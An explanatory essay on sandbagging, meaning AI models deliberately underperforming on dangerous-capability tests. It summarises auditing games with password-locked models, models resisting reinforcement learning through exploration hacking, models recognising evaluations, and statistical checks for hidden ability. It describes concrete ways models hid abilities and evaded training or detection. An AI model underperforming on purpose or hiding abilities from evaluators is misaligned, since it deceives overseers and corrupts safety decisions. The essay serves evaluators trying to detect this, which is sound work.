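The penalty is a verbal warning, followed by a yellow card if the team does it again at the same event. That is mild, and the offence is also hard to prove. FIRST says it doesn't want to punish "alternate strategies", and partners may plan their own match. They could decide, for example, that one robot should keep scoring instead of climbing. The referee sees only a robot that didn't climb, which could equally be due to a weak battery, a cautious driver or a request from team D.

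Results alone rarely show whether a team failed on purpose. Suppose a team succeeds in 80% of its climbs. It has only a 0.8% chance of failing in all of its last three matches, so three failures look suspicious. But at an event with 40 such teams, there is more than a one in four chance that at least one of them will fail three times through bad luck. Officials would need a message or a witness to show that a team had thrown a match.

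### Tests that reward failure

Robot contests offer little guidance beyond this point, because most entrants want to win. A robot that climbed on Friday has shown that it can climb, even if it fails on Saturday, but an evaluator testing a new model may have no earlier success to compare with. And a robot's team makes any decision to lose, whereas a model might itself underperform deliberately.

Dangerous-capability evaluations reward failure by design, because a low score can mean an earlier release and fewer restrictions. Evaluators can't simply remove this reward the way FIRST did in 2011, because one purpose of the test is to spare harmless models from safeguards they don't need.

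A score can be too low without anyone intending it, most often because of weak elicitation. A poor harness is enough to cause this, as happened with GLM 5.1's low first score on programming tasks.

A developer can also lower a model's score, for example by choosing a low effort setting, allowing few attempts, or telling the model to do badly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and were then told to reach particular lower scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were better at underperforming on request. The experiment doesn't show that models would choose to underperform without being told to.

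Some training has the same effect by accident. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only suppress it. Training a model not to refuse requests may also stop its open refusals but leave it giving poor answers without saying so.

The remaining cause is sandbagging by the model itself, for instance to avoid retraining or restrictions. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this from holding back on safety work, such as reporting a program's obvious flaws but not the ones that are hard to find. Sandbagging on safety work may be even harder to notice, because the reviewer usually has no answer key.

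### An audit that suspected the wrong models

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform. It also chose the tasks, which included programming, science questions, hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models. It was given a small honest model, Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison.

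The two sandbaggers were password-locked, so they underperformed unless a particular string or format appeared in the input. This let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. Cedar's password was a set of unusual symbols at the start of the input. Oak showed its hacking ability only when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

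| Model | What the red team built | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates Llama-3.1-8B on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

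In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It judged only Oak correctly and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It suspected Yew because it expected a larger model to do better than Llama-3.1-8B, although the two were essentially the same.

Prompting misled the blue team most. The team expected a sandbagger to improve sharply under some prompts, but honest models improved just as much, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, picked up signs of deception in Cedar. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

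In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a question from the test, and Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tasks. This brought the number of correct verdicts to two. The blue team ran out of time before training Oak on a hacking task. When the researchers did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 when they used the password.

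The method recovered the hidden ability in both sandbaggers, but it was worse at identifying them, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 10 on some reasoning tasks. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the moves in the example.

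Someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the blue team's one correct verdict is weak evidence that it did worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't get a reliable error rate from a single blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice game. The scoring may also have distorted the blue team's stated probabilities. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every honest model, and the researchers think it probably exaggerated its confidence for that reason.

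### Can more training recover a hidden ability?

Training a model on correct answers requires someone to supply them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them, because it strengthens whichever of the model's own attempts earn more reward. But if the model avoids making good attempts, there are none to strengthen. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could resist training this way.

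The training method compares several attempts at the same question. If one of eight attempts is right, it earns a higher reward than the group's average, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. If all eight are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Researchers trained versions of an open model, Qwen3-14B, to do badly on four-option biology questions. One version tried to pick any wrong answer, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another tried to pick the shortest answer, and its accuracy stayed flat under the same training. The second version followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the first, so the choice of strategy mattered more than how consistently the model followed it. A fixed rule probably resists the training better because the model's attempts vary less.

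In a more realistic experiment, the model wrote faulty code when the task imported Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. It passed about 65% of tests without the import and 20% with it. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the hidden ability in a lightly trained version but had little effect on a more heavily trained one. An evaluator who saw only the heavily trained version's results might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

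Training on correct examples worked much better. It restored the heavily trained version's full performance in about 100 steps, using examples from a smaller model. On biology questions with a search tool, 10 steps were enough. The examples don't have to come from a stronger model, which is useful when the strongest model available is the one suspected of underperforming.

Jang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning had worked better in a 2024 study, where it mostly recovered the abilities of password-locked models. Those models imitated a weaker one, while the newer models reasoned about how to underperform. This reasoning may also have made them easier to catch. GPT-5-mini could reliably distinguish models that deliberately wrote faulty code from those that were simply weak, even when given only their final code and a short explanation.

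The researchers had trained these models to resist, so the results don't show how often a model would resist without being trained to. They also tested leading models that had no such training. Some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, and they did so more often when they found that information in their surroundings than when the prompt supplied it. The models were better at devising such a plan than at carrying it out.

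### Recognising a test

A model must recognise a dangerous-capability test to underperform on it selectively. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and asked which were which. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, which is 0.5 for guessing.

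AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 might recognise about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real conversations for tests. If it underperformed whenever it classified a conversation as a test, it would also underperform in about 20% of real conversations, and its developer would probably notice. It could avoid this by underperforming only on subjects that few ordinary users ask about, such as dangerous viruses.

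These scores depend partly on how the researchers built the test. In a comparison of six models, every model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than transcripts written by other models. Li and colleagues attribute about 11% of the variation in such ratings to which model wrote the transcript. The wording of the question also matters, and a set of wordings chosen for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. The test also assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model could sandbag on this test too, to hide its ability to recognise tests.

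It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied across models. In another study it cites, adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models.

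*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The share in which it recognised the test could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. The paper also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the test. Most of this evidence concerns how well models behave, so we can learn little from it about how often they hide dangerous abilities.

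### Wrong answers that reveal knowledge

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this idea to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A score of 12 would be three standard deviations below that average, which is hard to explain by ignorance.

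When told to underperform, the small models in that study favoured certain answer positions instead. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B put 58% of its answers on options E and F. An evaluator can look for this pattern by shuffling the options, since a model that is answering the questions should follow the correct answer to its new position. But a model that defaults to E on questions it can't answer would produce much the same pattern. Neither check would be likely to catch Cedar, which had learned to make the mistakes of a real, weaker model.

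### What zero successes in 60 tries can show

Suppose a model attempts a cyberattack 60 times and never succeeds. If each try has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick approximation of 5%. A rate that low can still matter, because an attacker with a 4.9% chance per try would have an even chance of getting in at least once in 14 tries.

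The calculation also assumes that the model was trying every time. If it makes a real attempt only some of the time, the test limits the product of its success rate and the share of real attempts:

| Share of tries in which the model makes a real attempt | Upper bound on its success rate when trying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 0% | No limit |

More attempts don't solve this problem. After 6,000 failures, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.05%, but a model that failed on purpose could still be able to succeed every time.

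Repeating the same task can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the evaluator runs ten tasks six times each and the model always makes the same mistake on a given task, the 60 tries provide only as much evidence as ten. The upper bound is then about 26%, even if the model is doing its best.

### Making a low score harder to fake

An outside evaluator can choose the prompts, the harness and the number of attempts, which removes the developer's easiest ways to lower a score. But independence doesn't help much against sandbagging without deeper access. The blue team identified Cedar only after it could train the models. A developer that won't hand over a model's weights could run the training itself to the evaluator's instructions, but the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had followed them. The evaluator also needs enough time, since the blue team missed Oak partly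 because it ran out.

A standard for elicitation could require a minimum number of attempts, a minimum effort setting, more than one harness and some training on correct examples. This would protect against weak elicitation and at least the simple forms of sandbagging that researchers have built so far. The examples need to come from the task itself, because training on other tasks didn't reliably expose a selective sandbagger like Oak. Such examples may be dangerous to write, and for some tasks nobody can write them. Training may also teach the model something new, so the test would overstate its original ability. For a safety decision, overstating ability is usually better than understating it, but it could delay a harmless model.

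Evaluators can also compare results on related tasks. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a version of this check that uses harmless questions. The researchers give a model a reason to sandbag by telling it that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to its modification. They then ask some questions plainly and others after a note saying they belong to such a test. Since the questions are no harder with the note, a model that does worse on them is responding to what it thinks the score will be used for.

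Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions with and without the note. It gets 14 right only without the note and 4 right only with it, and its results on the other 82 don't change. If the note made no difference, the 18 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. This check works if the model sandbags selectively and treats the note as true. It would miss a model like Cedar, which underperformed on nearly everything. But a developer has a reason to avoid broad underperformance, because it also lowers the scores that attract customers.

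A safety margin means acting before the score reaches the danger level. If the danger level is a 20% success rate, for example, the evaluator could require extra safeguards from 10%. Evaluators can base the margin on how much the scores of earlier models rose when other people found better ways to use them. A margin suits weak elicitation, where the errors tend to be moderate. But the faulty programmer in *Exploration Hacking* hid about 45 points, and with a margin that large, evaluators would treat almost every model as dangerous.

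Evaluators could also refuse to reward a low score they can't explain. The stricter safeguards would stay in place until the model had done as well as expected on harmless tasks that need the same skills, and had still failed the dangerous tasks after training on correct examples. Developers would then gain little from an unexplained failure, but a developer whose model really had uneven abilities would have to wait longer to release it.
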